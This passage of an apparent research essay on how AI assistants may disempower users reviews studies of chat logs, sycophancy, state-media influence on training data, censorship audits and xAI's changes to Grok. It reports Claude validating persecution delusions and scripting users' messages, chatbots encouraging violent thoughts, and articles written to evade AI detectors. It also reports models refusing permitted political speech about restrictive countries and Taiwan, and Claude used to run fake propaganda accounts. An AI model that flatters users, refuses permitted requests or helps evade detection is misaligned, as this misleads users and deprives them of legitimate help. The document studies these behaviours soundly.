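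| Less practice leaves people less able to work alone | Trials by Liu and colleagues; the Turkish school trial | Measured over short periods |
| Less able people are worse at catching errors | In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored lower on an intelligence test followed wrong advice more often | Measured between people, inferred for one person over time |
| People who check less come to rely on AI more | Workers who trust AI more report less critical thinking | Inferred |

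Liu and colleagues suggest that relying on AI could lead people to rely on it more, even if their skills stay the same. Someone who gets used to answers in seconds begins to expect every task to take seconds. Working alone then feels harder, which makes it more tempting to ask the assistant again. People who never struggle with a problem may also never find out that they could have solved it. There is no direct evidence for either idea yet.

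Mistakes that hurt the user can interrupt growing reliance on AI. People in the film experiments asked the AI less often when wrong answers cost them money. A programmer whose code crashes, or a cook whose cake collapses, soon learns where an assistant is weak. People rarely get such quick feedback on political or medical advice. A voter who picks the wrong candidate because of a bad summary may never find out, so reliance could grow furthest on subjects where errors are hardest to see.

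To test the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same people for about a year. They would randomly give some of them an assistant for part of their work, regularly test how many planted errors each person caught, and then let everyone choose how much to use the assistant.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

People have lost skills by relying on machines before, apparently without losing power over their lives. Few adults do long division by hand, and many drivers couldn't cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map. Most would say they gained, since they can now do calculations and make journeys that would once have been too hard for them.

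AI assistants also give people abilities they never had. A tenant who can't write a formal letter can send a convincing complaint, and someone who can't afford a lawyer can find out what a contract means. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with a 30-second limit and an assistant that gave correct answers did far better than people working alone with no time limit. It would be odd to call such people disempowered because they couldn't have done as well without help.

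Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading, such as using a calculator or satellite navigation for a particular task, from what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer without assessing it. The difference is one of attitude, which can be hard to observe and isn't necessarily harmful. For example, many people rightly trust a calculator without checking its answers.

A better test asks what the lost skill was for. Losing it reduces someone's agency if they needed it to

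- notice that the system was wrong or was serving someone else,
- refuse its advice and carry on without it, or
- switch to a different system or person.

A driver who can't read a map passes this test easily. They can tell when they've arrived in the wrong town, ignore an instruction to turn into a river, and install another navigation app in a minute. A calculator user needs to know slightly more. To notice that a mistyped number has produced a £4,000 restaurant bill, they have to know roughly what dinner for two should cost. This is a good reason to keep teaching children to estimate, though they don't need long division to catch such mistakes.

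The endoscopists are a different case because a doctor who gets worse at spotting growths also gets worse at noticing when the AI has missed one. Similarly, a voter who has forgotten how to compare candidates can still vote and refuse any recommendation, but may not know when to refuse. Liu and colleagues make a related point about children, who need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra. A child who never learns the basics may later be unable to judge many things besides fractions.

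People can also notice an AI system's errors and be unable to stop using it. Suppose a tax office lets an AI system assess returns for ten years, and the staff who could do it by hand retire. Taxpayers may still spot mistakes and complain, but the office can't switch the system off, because then nobody would collect any tax.

Not everyone needs every skill. Most people can't inspect a bridge, but they are safe because engineers can and somebody listens to them. Similarly, many of a country's voters could rely on AI without serious harm, provided that its informed elite, such as journalists and researchers, kept the skills to catch the AI's errors.

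### Defaults and the cost of leaving

A habit of relying on AI benefits whoever controls the system only if many people rely on the same one and find it hard to leave. Companies can influence both, most easily by making their own assistant the default. Google Search now shows AI-written answers, for example, so people can start relying on AI without deciding to. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described people adopting "one seamless search experience" across Google's AI features.

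The last of the film experiments tested the effect of showing advice automatically. Without money at stake, people declined to answer 1% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and 35% when they had none. The results were almost the same when people had to ask for advice. But those people asked on about five questions in six, so showing it automatically had little room to change the results. Outside the laboratory, where most people don't consult a chatbot about most things, showing advice by default could make a bigger difference.

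Switching from one chatbot to another has so far been easy. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users earlier in the year but faced growing competition, according to CTV News. Google's gains show that users have alternatives. Switching may become harder as assistants do more than answer questions. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities for their users. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the launch, describes a way to sign in to 16 other companies' products with a ChatGPT account and use one's ChatGPT subscription there.

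These features are convenient, and OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason to offer them. They also plausibly make it harder to leave. A user whose assistant manages appointments, remembers three years of conversations and opens a dozen other services would have to rebuild all of that after switching. Employees may have no choice, because their employer picks the assistant. Rules that let people take their data and settings with them would make switching easier, as being able to keep a phone number makes it easier to change networks.

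The difficulty of leaving an assistant and the loss of skill make each other worse. Suppose people leave once they notice more harm than they would put up with to avoid switching. If they notice half of the harm, the assistant's controller can do twice that amount before they leave. If they are so used to the assistant that they notice only a tenth, the controller can do ten times that amount. When switching is no trouble, even inattentive users leave as soon as they notice any harm, and when users notice all of it, the controller can do only a limited amount even if switching is hard.

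## What logs of real conversations show

In the experiments on reliance, researchers gave participants an AI to use and made some of its answers wrong on purpose. Logs of ordinary conversations show how often people hand decisions to an assistant of their own accord. The main study of such logs is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. It covers 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. Douglas and Duvenaud had earlier written about gradual disempowerment with Kulveit.

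### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call people situationally disempowered to the extent that

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or
- their actions don't fit those values.

"Situationally" means within a person's circumstances, whatever they are. A prisoner may see their position clearly and act on their own values, and a millionaire may be thoroughly deceived.

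The researchers give the example of a plan to clear a forest for a local development. An assistant might distort a resident's belief by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might distort a value judgement by leading a resident who values the forest to rank economic needs above it. Or it might distort an action by misstating a busy resident's position in a public comment they asked it to write and then submit. That resident still knows the facts and what they want, but officials who read the comment won't know what the resident wants.

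As with the driver who can't read a map, losing a skill doesn't count in itself.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user's values were, so they mostly rated disempowerment potential, meaning how far a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it did. They compare this to seeing a doctor. Doctors know more than their patients and control prescriptions, so they have the potential to disempower patients even if they always act in their patients' interest.

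Each rating was none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, it was mild if the assistant let a mistaken statistic pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. For value judgements, the scale ran from a user occasionally asking the assistant's opinion to trusting only its ethical guidance. For actions, it ran from asking "should I send this now?" to handing over many decisions in different areas of life.

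The researchers used the same four levels to rate what they call amplifying factors, which don't disempower anyone by themselves but may make disempowerment more likely. The factors are seeing the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as during a bereavement or a mental health crisis.

### Rating conversations that nobody reads

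To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were plainly technical or factual and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message. It then described what the user and the assistant had done, and software grouped similar descriptions so that a model could summarise each group.

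To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales. The two ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

These checks are reasonable for common ratings but weak for rare ones. Opus rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. That is 1% of the conversations that passed the screening, so if Opus wrongly gave this rating to one in a hundred of them, errors could account for the whole figure. A check of fifty conversations, chosen to include many severe cases, can't rule this out. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

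### How common it is

The table combines the paper's figures with approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
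| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

Severe cases are rare, but assistants have many users. At these rates, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did roughly 5% of those on society and culture and on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. Signs of actual distortion were most common in conversations on society and culture, at about 0.65%, slightly above the rate for relationships. The society and culture category probably includes much of what people ask about public affairs, but the published figures don't separate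 out politics.

Disempowerment potential was higher in conversations with stronger amplifying factors. This fits the idea that people in trouble are easier to mislead, but the same model rated both the potential and the factors from the same text, so an alarming conversation may have raised both ratings.

### Scripted messages and persecution stories

In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every romantic message they sent. Claude supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions, such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Users appeared to send the texts with little or no change and came straight back for the next one, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges.

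Some of them regretted it. In roughly 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to partners, former partners or relatives, and many then complained that the words weren't really theirs. "It wasn't me" is one of the phrases in the summary. (The phrases in these summaries are illustrations and not exact quotations, again for privacy.)

Users in another group believed that people were watching or plotting against them. They told Claude about ordinary events, such as a technical glitch or something a colleague had done, and asked whether they were crazy. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users treated each answer as proof and returned with a larger plot, which might include relatives, employers and intelligence agencies. Claude rarely questioned whether their claims were plausible.

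Some users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. The scripted messages differ in an important way, because a person who regrets sending one has noticed that something went wrong and can stop.

About 50 less dramatic cases matter more for politics. In these, users had Claude write complete news articles, mostly on military or political subjects, and asked for text that would get past AI detectors. The researchers counted this as potential distortion of the user's actions because the user contributed almost nothing to the article. The articles are also a small example of flooding, and readers had no way to know that nobody had thought them through.

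In all three kinds of distortion, users typically asked for the responses they received. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement, with Claude going along. The conversations therefore look more like the advice in Egorov and Sonin's model, which is tilted to please, than like propaganda.

### Users approved

Claude.ai users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions, and the researchers found a similar pattern across subjects.

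Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, presumably because many of them had said they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about actions users regretted, such as sending a bad break-up message, but not about false beliefs, such as belief in an imaginary conspiracy.

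People who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more balanced reply. The experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. Most participants who had a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They liked how easy the conversation was and how well understood they felt, but they didn't think its advice was better.

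### Whether training discourages such replies

Developers often train an assistant on scores from a preference model, a second model that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. If the preference model gave disempowering replies lower scores, training would tend to remove them even though users like them.

To test whether a preference model discourages disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues created 360 conversations likely to elicit such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of them. If it gave disempowering replies lower scores, their share of the selected answers should have fallen as the sets grew. That share hardly changed, although the researchers had trained the preference model to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies.

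One example shows how hard it is to say what an assistant should do. A tired user who has a report due at five and hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating first. The one that gives orders scored 0.838, and the one that hands the decision back to the user scored −0.139. Most people would probably prefer the orders too, and would lose little by following them. The model that labelled the replies was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave identical advice different labels only because one version added a phrase like "you know best". The test is better evidence that the preference model did not account for the problem than that the replies were harmful.

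On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that gave users' approval more weight in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update aimed to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the way the model talked, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI went ahead because its other test results were positive. The ratings weren't the only cause, since OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the chatbot's memory.

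### Why the rate rose

In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual belief distortion reached about 1% of these conversations by August, then partly declined.

The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it built up over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have raised the rate at once. Conversations about high-risk subjects made up a growing share of the total, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether users had become more willing to confide in an AI or different people had started giving feedback.

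They also suggest that as models improved, fewer users complained about simple failures, so other kinds of conversation made up more of the sample. Their monthly figures fit this explanation. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% in November 2025, and software development, where such failures are easy to spot, shrank as a share of the data. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that Claude was disempowering a growing share of its users.

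### Logs from other researchers

Most conversations with Claude look healthier than the ones above. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. They judged that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%. Users were more careful when the stakes were higher. They accepted Claude's output as is in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones, and the high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long.

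This doesn't contradict the Anthropic study, because someone can direct an assistant without judging what it produces. The user who asked for every romantic message was, in a sense, directing the conversation. The Stanford team also had little evidence that its categories were reliable. For each question, it adjusted its instructions until an AI model agreed perfectly with human raters on ten public conversations, but agreement on ten examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others. Anthropic (2026), which supplied the data and had no say over the conclusions, acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

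Sycophancy is also more common in some subjects than others. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated rater judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they did not. This is a problem for the usual advice to question what an AI says, because a user who objects may talk it into agreeing.

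OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT per user rather than per conversation. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that, in a given week, 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million and 700,000 people.

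Researchers can also ask people to donate their conversations, which lets them link the logs to other facts about the users. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, did this with 766 people who had completed a depression questionnaire. In a sample weighted towards health topics, those with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of conversations, compared with 5.3% for the rest. Although they sought support more often, ChatGPT suggested professional help about equally often to both groups in conversations about health (16.9% and 16.0%). It seemed to agree uncritically a little more with the people who had more symptoms, but this difference did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for subject and other factors.

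The persecution stories have close parallels in logs from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 such users, many of them members of a support group. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had markers of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Journalists had checked some of these users' accounts, so the harm is better established than in the anonymous Claude data. But the researchers chose these cases because they had gone badly, so the percentages don't describe chatbot use in general.

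### What the logs leave out

Logs show what people typed but rarely what they valued. Two people may send the same AI-written apology, one because it says exactly what they meant and the other because they couldn't face thinking about it, and both conversations would get the same rating. The ratings may also miss people who were badly misled, since someone who acts on bad advice and never returns to mention it leaves no sign of this in the log. The rates of potential disempowerment therefore probably overstate the harm, while the rates of actual distortion probably understate it.

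The logs also leave out most of what happens outside the chat. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals, but others may have done so without mentioning it. The logs have no comparison group either. A man who asks Claude whether his wife is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who might also have taken his side. And because Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether a user was becoming more dependent over time.

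Claude's rates may not apply to other products, especially companion apps designed for friendship or romance, because these products behave differently and attract different people. Researchers have studied companion apps mainly through donated transcripts, and *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that users choose which transcripts to share. After removing role-play and very short chats, the paper had 145 usable transcripts from Replika and Character.AI.

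### What companies have changed

Anthropic used its guidance study to identify how people push back until Claude gives in. It built artificial conversations about relationships around these patterns and trained Claude Opus 4.7 on them. It then tested the new model by giving it the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and that it also improved on other subjects. Other parts of the training had changed too, so the company can't say how much of the improvement came from the artificial conversations. But the result suggests that developers can train against the preference for pleasing replies.

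In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, focusing on mental health and drawing on advice from more than 170 experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that replies falling short of OpenAI's standards dropped by 65–80%. On a test of whether the model avoids encouraging emotional reliance, GPT-5's score rose from 0.507 in August to 0.976 in October. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

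Both companies have had trouble detecting harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss a pattern that develops over time. OpenAI now uses what it calls safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only gradually. According to OpenAI, this work so far covers only self-harm and harm to others. It therefore isn't designed to detect when a user has stopped writing their own messages or making up their own mind.

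## Who shapes what deployed models say: audits and documented cases

In Anthropic's logs, users typically asked for the answers that risked misleading them. A government or company can also influence an assistant's answers without the user asking or knowing. There is good evidence that this already happens, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident. Almost all of that evidence concerns what the models write, and researchers have hardly begun to measure whether it changes what readers believe.

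### How an audit works

Outsiders can rarely see how a company trained or instructed its model, so they infer any slant from its answers. Because a single answer reveals little, auditors ask questions in pairs that differ in only one respect, such as the leader named, the language or the politics of the supposed user. If a model writes a protest flyer against King Charles III but refuses to write one against Xi Jinping, the change of name may explain the refusal.

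Models generate text partly at random, so a model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time. Auditors therefore repeat each question, five times in some studies and a hundred in others, and compare how often each response occurs. To find out whether a model has changed, they put the same questions to a later version, or to the same version with the company's old instructions. They also need control questions. If a model describes China more favorably in Chinese than in English, for example, they have to check whether it also describes Britain more favorably in Chinese.

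### Government text in training data

China's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers across the country print. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for wording from 530,694 scripted articles and nearly 200,000 more from a government-backed study app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with the government's text. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

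Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who excluded all of those sites would still take in most of the government's wording, because other people had copied it.

Companies don't publish their training data, so researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. The models had probably seen those phrases in training.

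To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. After just 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed the model's description of China from an autocracy to a democracy.

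This shows cause and effect in one small model. Developers train commercial models on such articles mixed with a vast amount of other text, then train them further, so the effect could be much smaller. The evidence on commercial models comes from asking them the same questions in two languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but picked it only about half the time when the questions were about other subjects. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

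The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to most of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. This may be because people who write in that language think better of their government, though a government that controls the press has helped form those opinions. On their companion website, the researchers repeat some of the tests with newer models.

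Waight and colleagues believe Beijing's influence on American AI has so far been an indirect and unintentional side effect of propaganda aimed at Chinese readers, and none of this evidence shows that it was intended. They worry that governments will now try to influence models deliberately. State media are well placed to do so because they often give their articles away, while independent newspapers charge for theirs.

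Speakers of small languages are the most exposed to state media's influence on models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which draws on 118 million state media articles, reports that these make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. State media can also influence answers after training, when an assistant searches the web. Searching state media aimed at foreigners made a model's answers differ more between languages.

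### What Chinese law requires

The slant in Chinese models is partly deliberate, and the rules behind it are public. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator checks how models answer sensitive questions and can fine companies or shut them down.

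Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

Some answers were false or misleading, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. This measure is less reliable than the refusal rate because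 the automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, and a wrong answer can result from a lack of knowledge.

Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models refused only because they had learned from censored text. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training data played some part. But the gap between the two languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain their refusals. The Chinese model that refused least, ChatGLM, was also the only one released before the rules took effect. This suggests that the rules mattered, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it came out of a university. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the difference.

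Most of these models date from 2023, and a newer one shows a sharper divide between languages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An American agency has an interest in finding fault with Chinese products, but others have found a similar pattern. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) questioned 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages and found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

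Pan and Xu expect censored models to do the most harm to people who know the least about a subject. Someone who has heard of Liu Xiaobo will know that a model is wrong to call him a Japanese scientist, but someone looking him up for the first time may believe it. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it yet.

### Western models and other people's censorship laws

Western companies sometimes produce similar results without an obvious order from anyone. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Its researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising those in power, while the other five (Chile, Japan,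 Taiwan, Britain and the United States) don't. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of requests about the others.

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
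| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

(One of the Board's own tables appears to attach some figures to the wrong models. The figures here follow its text.)

Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, even though the researchers wrote in English from Australia, where those laws don't apply. A Thai exile in Sydney could therefore find it harder to get help with a flyer than a British republican would.

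The Board could not tell whether this was deliberate. Developers train models to avoid putting people in danger, so a cautious model may refuse to criticise a king because the criticism could endanger the user. Two results suggest that loyalty to these governments doesn't explain the refusals. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it answered whether to support one of the restrictive governments, its answer was no, usually citing human rights. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has free speech, and only 7.5% of those about the other four freer places. Its refusals seem to have depended on the sensitivity of the subject as much as on the law.

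Google's chatbot has also treated languages differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes earlier research which found that the chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Whatever Google intended, this left people who asked in Russian with less information about him.

### Do models favour their own leaders?

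In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers' home countries determine their models' politics, in which case a Chinese model would prefer Xi and a French one would prefer Emmanuel Macron. In March 2025, they asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

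DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the three Western models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it rated Macron above Xi, gave Xi a slightly below-neutral score on human rights, and rated Taiwan and Japan above the other places on the list. Mistral, a French company's model, rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rated Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, highly at a time when Musk was criticising him.

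So the models favour their developers' home countries, but less than one might expect, probably because all four learned from much of the same English-language text. DeepSeek's working notes before it rated Xi included a reminder to avoid commenting on his domestic policies, which hints at something more deliberate.

The team also tested whether a favourable view leads a model to accept flattering falsehoods, such as a story that Putin knelt before Xi. It told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how much to like each leader, then asked whether they agreed with the stories. The more a model was told to like a leader, the more it agreed. This may show only that models play the role they are given, and it doesn't show that they would repeat such a story unprompted.

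### How xAI changed Grok

Grok is the best-documented case of an owner changing an assistant's politics. In February 2025, it briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found the instruction that caused this, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

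On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain that someone had made an unauthorised change. A change this clumsy is easy to catch because users notice when answers have nothing to do with their questions.

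Musk announced the next change himself. When a user complained that Grok was too progressive, he said it was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that users had noticed a shift to the right after Grok said that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". After Grok also praised Hitler, which xAI can't have intended, the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

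The New York Times then measured the change by putting 41 political questions to Grok, using the instructions xAI had given it at different dates, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July instructions, it named the left. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers, which is strong evidence that the instructions caused the slant.

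Instructions are therefore an imprecise way to shape what a model says, though they can change its answer to a single question overnight. Grok once named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok then named low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns, according to WUSF (2025).

The reporters could rerun old versions because xAI had published its instructions. If a company keeps its instructions secret, or changes its model through training, auditors can examine only the model's answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a method for detecting hidden political instructions from answers alone. The method detected a conservative Christian slant that the researchers had written into Grok 4's long, published instructions, though they tried only one such change.

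Timoneda found a later, less visible change to Grok by comparing Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. On abortion, the newer version no longer adapted its answers to liberal users but still adapted them to conservatives. Its average position stayed about the same, so an audit that measured only the average would have missed the change. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company intended it.

Musk's Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, offers some evidence against simple favouritism. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. A program that estimates an author's politics rated nine in ten Republican biographies as more conservative on Grokipedia, while Democratic ones were the same on average. But the most liberal politicians'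 biographies were further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Grokipedia seems to describe each politician more as their supporters would.

Koch and Posztos found no sign that Republicans whose campaigns Musk's political action committee supported gained most from Grokipedia, as they should have if xAI had adjusted it to help Musk's allies. On their scale, biographies of the 27 Republicans in races where the committee spent heavily moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference well within the margin of error. The program can't always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their views, so part of the overall shift may be harmless.

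These studies measured Grok's answers and Grokipedia's articles, and none of them tested whether readers moved to the right.

### Propaganda that borrows a model

Some propagandists use AI companies' assistants instead of building their own. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for several clients. It used Claude to decide when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. In June of that year, OpenAI's investigators said the operations they had caught hadn't generally attracted more engagement by using AI.

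The intent in such cases is clear, but the effect is not, because a reply to a fake account doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. The companies also know only about operations they have detected on their own models, so their reports omit propagandists who avoid detection or run a downloaded model on a private computer.

### How audits can mislead

Asking a model for a rating from 1 to 5 makes it express an opinion that it might never volunteer. Timoneda cites research in which 25 of 26 models fell in the same left-libertarian quarter of a popular political questionnaire. In another study, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Ratings also miss what a model leaves out. A model could give Xi a poor score on human rights and still refuse to say what happened in Tiananmen Square.

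Timoneda tried to get closer to ordinary use with 7,500 scripted conversations. In each, the scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to answer any of them. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, though it didn't adapt its position to theirs. Grok agreed only with conservatives. An audit that ignored refusals or never told the model who was asking would have missed most of these differences.

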